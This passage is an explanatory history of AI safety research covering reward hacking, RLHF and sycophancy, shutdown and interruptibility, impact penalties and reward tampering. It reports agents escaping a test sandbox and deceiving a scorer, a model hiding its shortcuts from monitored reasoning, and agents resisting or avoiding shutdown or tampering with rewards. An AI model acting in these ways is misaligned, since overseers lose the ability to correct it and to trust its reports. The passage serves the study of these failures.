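Researchers have continued to catalogue incidents as well as measure them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports, of which an AI classifier labelled only 217 as reward hacking and 121 as severe. Like Krakovna's list, these collections can't show how often such incidents happen, but they include harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents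 taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### When a penalty hides the shortcut

Developers can penalise cheating during training, but only the cheating they detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the penalty by reading the reasoning would therefore have overestimated its success.

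This is another example of Goodhart's law, with discussion of shortcuts as the proxy for taking them. Before the penalty, reading the model's reasoning was a useful way to find shortcuts. Under the penalty, the model could improve its score by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning while still taking them. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

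Penalising the actions themselves has a similar weakness if the monitor misses some cheats, because training then favours those. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the model learn from flagged cheats but confines the resulting changes to a separate set of weights, which the developer removes after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could remove even cheats the monitor had missed, and the models still learned the intended task.

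## Can human judgments replace a hand-written reward?

After OpenAI's boat learned to circle a lagoon for points, the lab suggested asking people to judge an agent's behaviour. It tried this the following year with DeepMind's safety team. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents that never saw a score and learned what to do from people who compared pairs of short video clips.

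The approach is meant for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily define or demonstrate it. For example, it is unclear how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Demonstrating the task is also hard when the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human's.

### Earlier work and the cost of feedback

Earlier researchers had already studied learning from human approval. In 2008, Knox and Stone's *TAMER* described an agent that learned to predict how a human trainer would reward each action and then chose the action with the highest predicted reward. At Tetris, it cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game and learned about ten times faster than the best agents that trained without a person. Their 2009 paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, recommended the approach for work such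 as driving and investment, where every failed trial costs money. In 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues proposed learning from comparisons of short clips, though they tested the idea on simulated judgments.

Deep RL made it much harder to train agents with human feedback, because an agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn one Atari game and nobody can watch it all. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour people would prefer. The agent received its rewards from this network, and people judged less than 1% of what it did.

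### From comparisons to a reward

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared.
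3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

To learn from a comparison, the reward model has to turn its rewards into a prediction of the person's choice. It adds up the rewards it predicts for every step of each clip, and calls the totals A and B. The chance that the person prefers the first clip is then:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

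Here exp(A) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power A. If the totals are 2 and 1, the chance is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 102 and 101 would give the same answer. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

People also make mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues assumed a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71 (0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5).

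Training then reduces the loss, which for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With a prediction of 0.71, the loss is 0.34 if the person picks the first clip and 1.23 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer changes the weights more. The allowance for mistakes limits the effect of a single mistake. If the totals differ by 10 and the person presses the wrong button, the loss is about 3, compared with 10 without the allowance. A tie counts half towards each clip, and the program discards pairs the person could not compare.

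Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their rewards. To choose which pairs to show people, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and selected those on which the three models' predictions varied most, since people's answers to those should be the most informative.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a score, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used to check the results. The judges were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the method. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically took three to five seconds to make each comparison.

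With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight simulated robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the people with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's answers did slightly better than those trained on the true score, perhaps because the reward model had learned to give credit for steps that usually lead to a reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on a robot called Ant, where they were more useful. The contractors had been asked to favour clips in which Ant stood upright, which helped the agents learn.

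The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. Agents learned something in most of the games but often did worse than agents trained with ordinary RL. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because clips of a second or two from that game are hard to understand. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human judgments did better than the one trained on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely earns points because it rarely overtakes another car, but the judges gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking. Each result with human judges came from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

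The best-known result, a backflip, had no score to check it against. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour, during which it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and found the resulting flip much less elegant. But they had made the comparisons themselves, so the flip they favored had been trained on their own preferences. They used the same method to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, with 800 comparisons.

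The human judgments cost little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. Reducing the number of judgments further would therefore have saved little money.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed the components of their method one at a time, using simulated judges. The most revealing failure came when they collected all the comparisons at the start. The reward model then learned only from the behaviour of an untrained agent, so it had no data on the new situations the agent reached as it improved. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and their rallies repeated the same shots endlessly.

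In some tasks, choosing the pairs on which the three models disagreed led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. Judging single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons on the robot tasks. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where rewards vary widely in size, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

### A grasp that fooled the judges

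The simulated hand that learned to hover between a ball and the camera came from this project. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the judges see how far the hand was from the ball.

The reward model worked as intended in this case, since it correctly predicted that people would approve of the clips. The judges saw the scene from one angle, from which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. More comparisons of the same clips would only have made the model more confident. The researchers could fix the problem because they knew what a real grasp was and could check that this was not one. People judging a long computer program or a medical plan may have no such way to check.

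### What happens when the reward model stops learning

A year later, some of the same researchers looked more closely at how agents exploit a reward model in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They first had to deal with another weakness of comparisons, which provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. If an agent explores at random and never does anything interesting, people have nothing worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone.

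Ibarz and colleagues had the agent imitate recordings of an expert player before it began learning from comparisons. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. With about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation at seven of nine games. They became superhuman at Pong and Enduro, which even a perfect imitator of a human player could not do.

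The researchers then took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did much worse at Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. The agents found behaviour that the frozen model rated highly but that earned few points, so the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed. This is the same failure as gaming a hand-written reward, except that the loopholes were in a learned model.

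Persistent exploitation appeared only when the reward model was frozen. If people keep judging new clips, an exploit appears in them once the agent uses it often. The judges then mark it down, and the reward model learns to give it a lower score. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that continuing feedback was effective against reward hacking in Atari games. However, most of their experiments used simulated judges that knew the true score. These judges could not make human errors such as mistaking a hovering hand for a grasp, so the experiments are stronger evidence that feedback must continue than that human feedback is enough.

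Agents trained on human judgments did clearly worse than those trained on simulated ones at Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The human judges had tried to help by favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trained the reward model to reward the attempt itself, and created what Ibarz and colleagues called "reward pits", in which the agent repeated a fruitless movement forever. The researchers also found no benefit from selecting clips by disagreement between several reward models, and went back to choosing at random.

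### The reward modelling agenda

In November 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers proposed a research programme based on this method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). They wanted to create agents that behave as their users intend. A reward model would learn what the user wants, and RL would work out how to achieve it. Researchers could then check the two parts separately and switch to a better RL algorithm without teaching the goal again.

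The agenda assumed that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, as networks had learned other fuzzy concepts such as the difference between cats and dogs. It also assumed that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues noted that this second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer means solving the problem, but they expected it to hold if the user also asks for an explanation.

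They supported the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. The analogy works when the judge can see everything that matters, as with a route on a map, but the people watching the robot hand could not see everything that mattered.

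They listed five challenges and ten approaches that might help. The table gives one approach for each challenge.

| Challenge | What could go wrong | A proposed approach |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People cannot give enough judgments at an affordable price | Use existing films and writing |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model misjudges situations unlike those it learned from | Keep collecting judgments while the agent learns |
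| Reward hacking | The agent finds loopholes in the reward model | Train agents to look for the loopholes, then correct them |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are too costly to make even once | Block dangerous actions outright |
| Reward-result gap | The agent behaves badly even though the reward is right | Adjust the reward to the agent's weaknesses |

Some of the approaches were expensive. Leike and colleagues estimated that paying people to annotate every film on the Internet Movie Database longer than 40 minutes, about 500,000 hours in all, would cost around $50 million.

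"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks too difficult for people to judge alone. Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so simpler agents are first trained to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. The user judges the novel with their help. The novel-writing agent might later help people judge something harder still. This is a version of amplification, Christiano's proposal for supervising strong systems with the help of weaker ones.

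The scheme's success depends on whether errors accumulate. If the summariser leaves out a plot flaw, the novelist still earns full reward, and an agent trained with the novelist's help may inherit the mistake and add others. Leike and colleagues called error accumulation an important open question. They suggested having some agents look for others' mistakes, which might reduce the errors at each stage.

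They hoped that a good enough reward model would also deal with side effects, resistance to shutdown and cheating when nobody is watching. They argued that if any behaviour avoids all these problems, some reward function must reward only that behaviour. This is true, but it does not show that a network can learn that function from the judgments people can give. They acknowledged this, and described loopholes in the reward model as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They also wrote that success was "not guaranteed" and left aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

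### Teaching GPT-2 to please its readers

The work then moved from games to language, where almost nothing comes with a score. OpenAI researchers also wanted language models that people could question and correct, because proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, depend on conversation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the best of four texts generated by a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. They fitted a reward model to these choices, using the same kind of formula with four options instead of two, and trained GPT-2 to generate texts that the reward model scored highly.

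A model trained only for this reward soon produces repetitive gibberish that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2:

reward = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the model in training would write it, ρ is the probability that the original model would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a text 100 times as likely, the logarithm of π/ρ is 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the text loses 0.46 points. The penalty keeps the writing coherent and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

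For simple changes of style, this worked with very few judgments. Readers preferred the story continuations of a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to those of the original model 88% of the time when judging for cheerfulness and 86% of the time when judging for vivid description.

Ziegler and colleagues also collected 60,000 comparisons each for summaries of news articles and of posts from the discussion site Reddit, but the models trained on them mostly copied. In the news summaries, 98% of sentences were copied whole from the source, compared with 71% in the Reddit summaries, though the models did learn to skip greetings and other preliminaries. The labellers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people, by 84% to 16% for news and 96% to 4% for Reddit, but they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries.

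According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers disagreed with the labellers and thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the main point better. They had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. A labeller who wants to work quickly can check whether a summary copies the source and, if it does, pick it without reading further.

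Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 29 of the copied news summaries and 26 of the copied Reddit summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the figures were 19 for news and 8 for Reddit, often because it mixed up names. The labellers' shortcut was therefore a fairly good guide to accuracy but not to overall quality, and the system, like the robot hand, had learned to do what its judges approved of.

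Part of the difficulty was that the task was unclear. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, two labellers agreed 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Even two of the researchers agreed only 61% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues thought it might be better to ask people to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two readers who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that both faults are real.

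Before one overnight run, a programmer rearranged some code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people would like least. Ordinarily this would also have turned the penalty for strange text into a bonus, and the model would have produced nonsense. But the same mistake reversed the penalty's sign a second time, so the penalty worked normally. The instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

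Ziegler and colleagues proposed a safeguard like the cord at a Toyota factory that lets any worker stop the production line. With it, a labeller who saw the text getting worse could have stopped the run. The accident also shows how heavily the result depends on a few lines of code around the reward model. The human judgments were sound and the network had learned them, but the knowledge needed to avoid offensive text could also be used to produce it fluently.

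### RLHF and the problem of flattery

The method that companies later used to make chatbots became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions. Recent research on its limits has focused particularly on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user when the user is wrong.

A small bias in human judgments can become a large one in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. With a penalty like the one used on GPT-2, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(k × r), then rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward and k is how strongly training favors high-reward answers, so a weak penalty means a large k.

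In a hypothetical example, a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees in 20% of its answers. Labellers prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the user 60% of the time, so the preference formula gives agreeing about 0.41 more reward. Training raises the rate of agreement to 27% if k is 1, 65% if k is 5, and 94% if k is 10, even though labellers prefer the correction 40% of the time. A model that never agreed with the false belief before training would not start to, because training multiplies the original probability of each answer, and a probability of zero stays zero.

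Shapira and colleagues contrasted this with training on tasks where a program can check the answer. A proof checker that rewards a false proof has a fault that someone can repair. A reward model that favours agreement, however, may accurately reflect what people preferred, so fitting it better to their judgments would not help. They proposed subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement rising above its original level. To do this, the developer has to recognise when a user's belief is false, which is often the hard part.

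It is less clear how strongly people favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable answer in a larger share of cases than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but in all three collections the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

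These figures weaken, but do not rule out, the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter them because they enjoy flattery. The calculation by Shapira and colleagues shows how training can magnify a small preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warned that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general. The averages also hide large differences. When users made mistaken moral claims, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries to represent diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A reward model's lessons therefore depend on who the judges are and what they think they are being asked.

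Replacing human judges with an AI model does not remove the problem. In one experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges' instructions played those values down. Placing a description of the user just before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points on average across 14 models, without any further training.

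## How were shutdown, side effects and reward tampering first studied?

Human feedback comes too late if an agent has already broken a vase, and it doesn't work if the agent has learned to avoid its off switch or alter its reward signal. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and Berkeley built small mathematical models of these problems and tested remedies in simulated grids a few squares wide.

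### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The designers want the robot to fetch the boxes, but it may learn from the interruptions that going outside yields less reward on average than sorting.

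Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with another, such as "stop moving". They called an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari agent, and a related method called Sarsa differ in the target towards which they adjust an action's estimated value:

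Q-learning target = reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa target = reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Suppose the discount γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10, and an override forces the agent to take one worth 2. Q-learning adds 9 to the reward, as it would without the override. Sarsa adds only 1.8, which lowers the estimated value of whatever the agent did just before the interruption. After enough interruptions, a Sarsa agent will avoid the places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which updates during an override use an action the agent would have chosen itself.

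A second example shows why maximising reward in the ordinary way can be unsafe. An agent can stay where it is and get a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a place where it gets 1 per step but people may interrupt it. With a discount of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if the chance of an interruption is one half or more. An agent that correctly predicts the interruptions therefore stays where nobody can interrupt it.

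The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which constant interruptions would prevent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore assumed that pressing the button does not always work, though the chance that it works rises towards certainty over time. A factory manager might not accept an emergency stop that sometimes fails during training. The proofs also assume that the reward function is correct, and they give the agent no reason to keep its button working.

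Orseau and Armstrong also showed that even an idealised agent, one that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. They offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown. They left open whether the same holds for methods that adjust a policy directly, and how to handle scheduled interruptions. For example, the owners of a robot that shuts down every night at 2 a.m. would want it to plan for the shutdown and put down whatever it is carrying.

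### Learning what a person wants

At Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues wanted an agent with a positive reason to accept shutdown. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), they pointed out two problems with using this method to teach robots human values. A robot that watches people in the morning may learn that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because a good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is.

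Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Both therefore benefit when the human teaches it to the robot.

One of their examples shows that the best way for a human to teach a robot can differ from the best way to do the task alone. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot can infer that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

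### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this idea to shutdown. A robot considering an action can act at once and bypass human control, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot is designed to maximise value to the human. Being off has a value of 0, but the robot is unsure of the action's value.

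Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with a chance of 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the difference:

incentive = (value of waiting) − (value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher) = 6 − 2 = 4

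Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot's incentive to let a rational human switch it off is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether its proposed action is good or bad. This is because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. A lightning strike could also switch the robot off, but the robot would have no reason to allow it because the strike would provide no information about the action.

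If the human in the example chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, however, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good expects 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10*e* from waiting, so it will ignore the human if she errs more than 5% of the time. A robot that is completely sure will ignore anyone who ever errs. Ignoring the human is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

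A robot that has no idea what people want cannot be useful, so there is a limit to how uncertain it should be. In simulations, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot more willing to wait but less valuable to its owner, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The game assumes that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from her use of the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

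### Carey's sign error

The theorem assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a game in which a programming mistake breaks this assumption. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, the robot's program has a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

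A robot with this mistake will always take the risky action. Both values it considers possible are higher than 1, and higher than the 0 it would get for shutting down, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. In 5% of games the result is −50. Even if the other 95% go perfectly, the average is −1.05, and the human would do better without the robot.

Carey then tried a simpler safeguard, a robot that must shut down when told to, whatever it believes. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. She gets a reward of 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the part of the game where the button works if it can. Armstrong's earlier proposal, utility indifference, gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would have received by continuing. This did not reliably help. The robot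 accepted shutdown if avoiding the button would reduce its reward. If it could gain a little by avoiding the button, for example by using the button's parts for another purpose, it did so.

Carey's objection is strong because an off switch is meant for cases when everything else has failed, including the robot's model of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named errors in that model as a topic for later work, but a guarantee that holds only without such errors fails when people most need it. The mistake was also realistic, since two years later a reversed sign at OpenAI caused a version of GPT-2 to learn to write what its readers liked least. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on one small piece of code that engineers can verify, not on all of a robot's beliefs and values. He had not found a design that did this without giving the robot a reason to avoid the button.

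### Three ways to penalise the wrong change

An agent that cannot be trusted to know what people value might at least disturb as little as possible. Amodei and colleagues had seen in 2016 that penalising every change is a bad way to achieve this. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked out why. They subtracted a penalty from the reward at every step:

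total reward = task reward − β × (distance of the present state from a baseline state)

The weight β has to be high enough to stop the agent from breaking a vase but low enough to let it break eggs for an omelette. The designer also has to choose the baseline and how to measure distance from it, and each choice can go wrong.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small world to show each failure. In the first, the baseline is the starting state, and the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. This is the same failure as that of the robot in the 2016 paper, which put back a chair an office worker had moved. In the second world, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and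 then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

A stepwise baseline avoids both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent then receives only one penalty for each change. The program also simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing more, so that it counts delayed effects, such as a vase that falls two steps after the agent puts it on a belt.

The third world tests the measure of distance. A box blocks the way to a goal, and the agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or sideways, where the agent can push it back. Under a simple measure, the penalty depends on whether the agent can restore the baseline exactly. It can't after either move, because even if it pushes the box back, it ends up on the other side of the box. Both moves therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter route, which leaves the box in the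 corner.

Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(present, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s and, in the discounted version, falls with every step needed to get there. Suppose the room has ten possible arrangements and we count only whether the agent can reach each one at all. If pushing the box into the corner makes six of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.6, compared with 0.1 if pushing it sideways makes only one unreachable. In the experiments, agents with this penalty pushed the box sideways.

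### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured an agent's impact by what else it could still achieve. The designer gives it a set of extra reward functions, which it never pursues, and it learns how well it could do at each. Its penalty for an action *a* in a state *s* is:

penalty = sum over the extra goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

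Q is the most reward the agent could expect on that goal after the action. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale, where the scale is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing. Suppose there are two extra goals, each with a Q value of 10 if the agent does nothing, and breaking a vase would reduce these values to 4 and 9. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 10 + 10 = 20. With λ at 0.67, the value in most of the experiments, the agent loses about 0.23 of reward for breaking the vase.

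Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random rather than writing them to mention vases, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They explained that an action that changes the ability to achieve one goal often changes the ability to achieve others. For example, going hiking takes someone further from both the airport and the office, and a crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of many different tasks.

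They compared the method, called attainable utility preservation or AUP, with ordinary Q-learning and the original form of relative reachability.

| Unwanted behaviour | Q-learning | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Does it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Bumping into a person | Does it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Disabling an off switch | Does it | Does it | Avoids it |
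| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Avoids it | Does it | Avoids it |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |

The off switch shows why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that has been shut down can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch leaves it more able to pursue every goal than waiting for shutdown would. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this gain. However, Krakovna and colleagues warned that penalising gains can also stop an agent from making useful changes.

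The table overstates how much the extra goals contributed. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. When Krakovna and colleagues later revised their paper to use the stepwise baseline, the two measures did equally well in the sushi, vase and box worlds.

AUP also needed a model of the future to pass the off-switch test. Without one, the agent compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for a single step. The two options appeared to differ by only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut down would have given a difference of 250, at the discount used in the experiments. The agent also never finished its task when the penalty's strength, λ, was above 1.

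### Loopholes in the penalties

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for measuring side effects when inaction would be disastrous. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road will crash if the agent driving it stops steering. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the spill adds nothing to the damage a crash would cause.

The penalty measures what the agent itself can do, so a more capable agent might get round it by building a powerful helper. The helper could pursue the main goal while holding the agent's own abilities at whatever level keeps the penalty low. A designer could try to penalise building the helper, but Armstrong, in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that this requires a definition of a helper, which he suspected nobody could give. One possible repair is to measure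 the agent's ability to achieve its main goal instead of random goals. A helper that makes the main goal easier to achieve would then raise the penalty.

No agent of the time could have built such a helper, but the penalties were meant for agents that could. The loophole also matters because passing five tests in a small grid does not reveal it.

### Rewards that cannot be trusted

An agent can defeat its designer's intent more directly by tampering with its reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treated this as one case of a general problem, in which the reward an agent observes differs from the true reward. A house robot may find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. A cleverer robot may take over the reward signal on purpose. An agent that learns from people may misread what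 they do.

They proved that no agent can solve this problem without further assumptions. For every world there is a mirror world in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, while the faults in the signal change so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. For example, if the agent observes a high reward for the shower and a low reward for baking cakes, either reward could be false.

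The robot can avoid this problem only if its designers know something about where the reward signal is faulty, for instance that it is reliable in the laboratory and wrong in at most a few other places. Everitt and colleagues showed that even then, an agent that reasons about the possible faults and maximises its expected reward can do almost as badly as possible. They suggested two remedies.

One solution is to let the agent learn about a state without being in it. In ordinary RL, everything the robot knows about the shower's reward comes from the sensor that the shower has damaged. If the robot can also learn from a person or a story that standing in a shower does not clean a house, it can compare the sources and discard the false one. Learning from human preferences has this advantage, since people can judge the shower from outside it.

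The other remedy is to optimise less hard. Suppose 20 rooms each give a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty shower appears to give 1 but actually gives 0. An agent that maximises apparent reward chooses the shower and receives nothing. An agent that picks at random among the 21 places that appear to give at least 0.9 receives about 0.86 on average. This works only while good places greatly outnumber faulty ones, so it protects better against accidental faults than against an agent that can create new ones.

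In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) used causal influence diagrams to study when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward. These diagrams use arrows to show how an agent's decisions, the state of the world and the reward affect one another. If arrows lead from a decision to the reward through the process that computes the reward, the agent may be able to get more reward by changing that process.

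The diagrams distinguish two kinds of tampering, which need different remedies. An agent can change the reward function, for example by editing the program that scores it, or it can leave the program alone and feed it false information. An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function gains nothing by editing that function, because the edit would not raise a plan's score under the current one. But that agent may still gain by covering its camera. To prevent this, the designer has to base the reward on what the agent believes about the room instead of what the camera shows. Everitt and colleagues concluded that a designer can remove the incentive for either form of tampering by combining design principles that address each.

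### AI Safety Gridworlds

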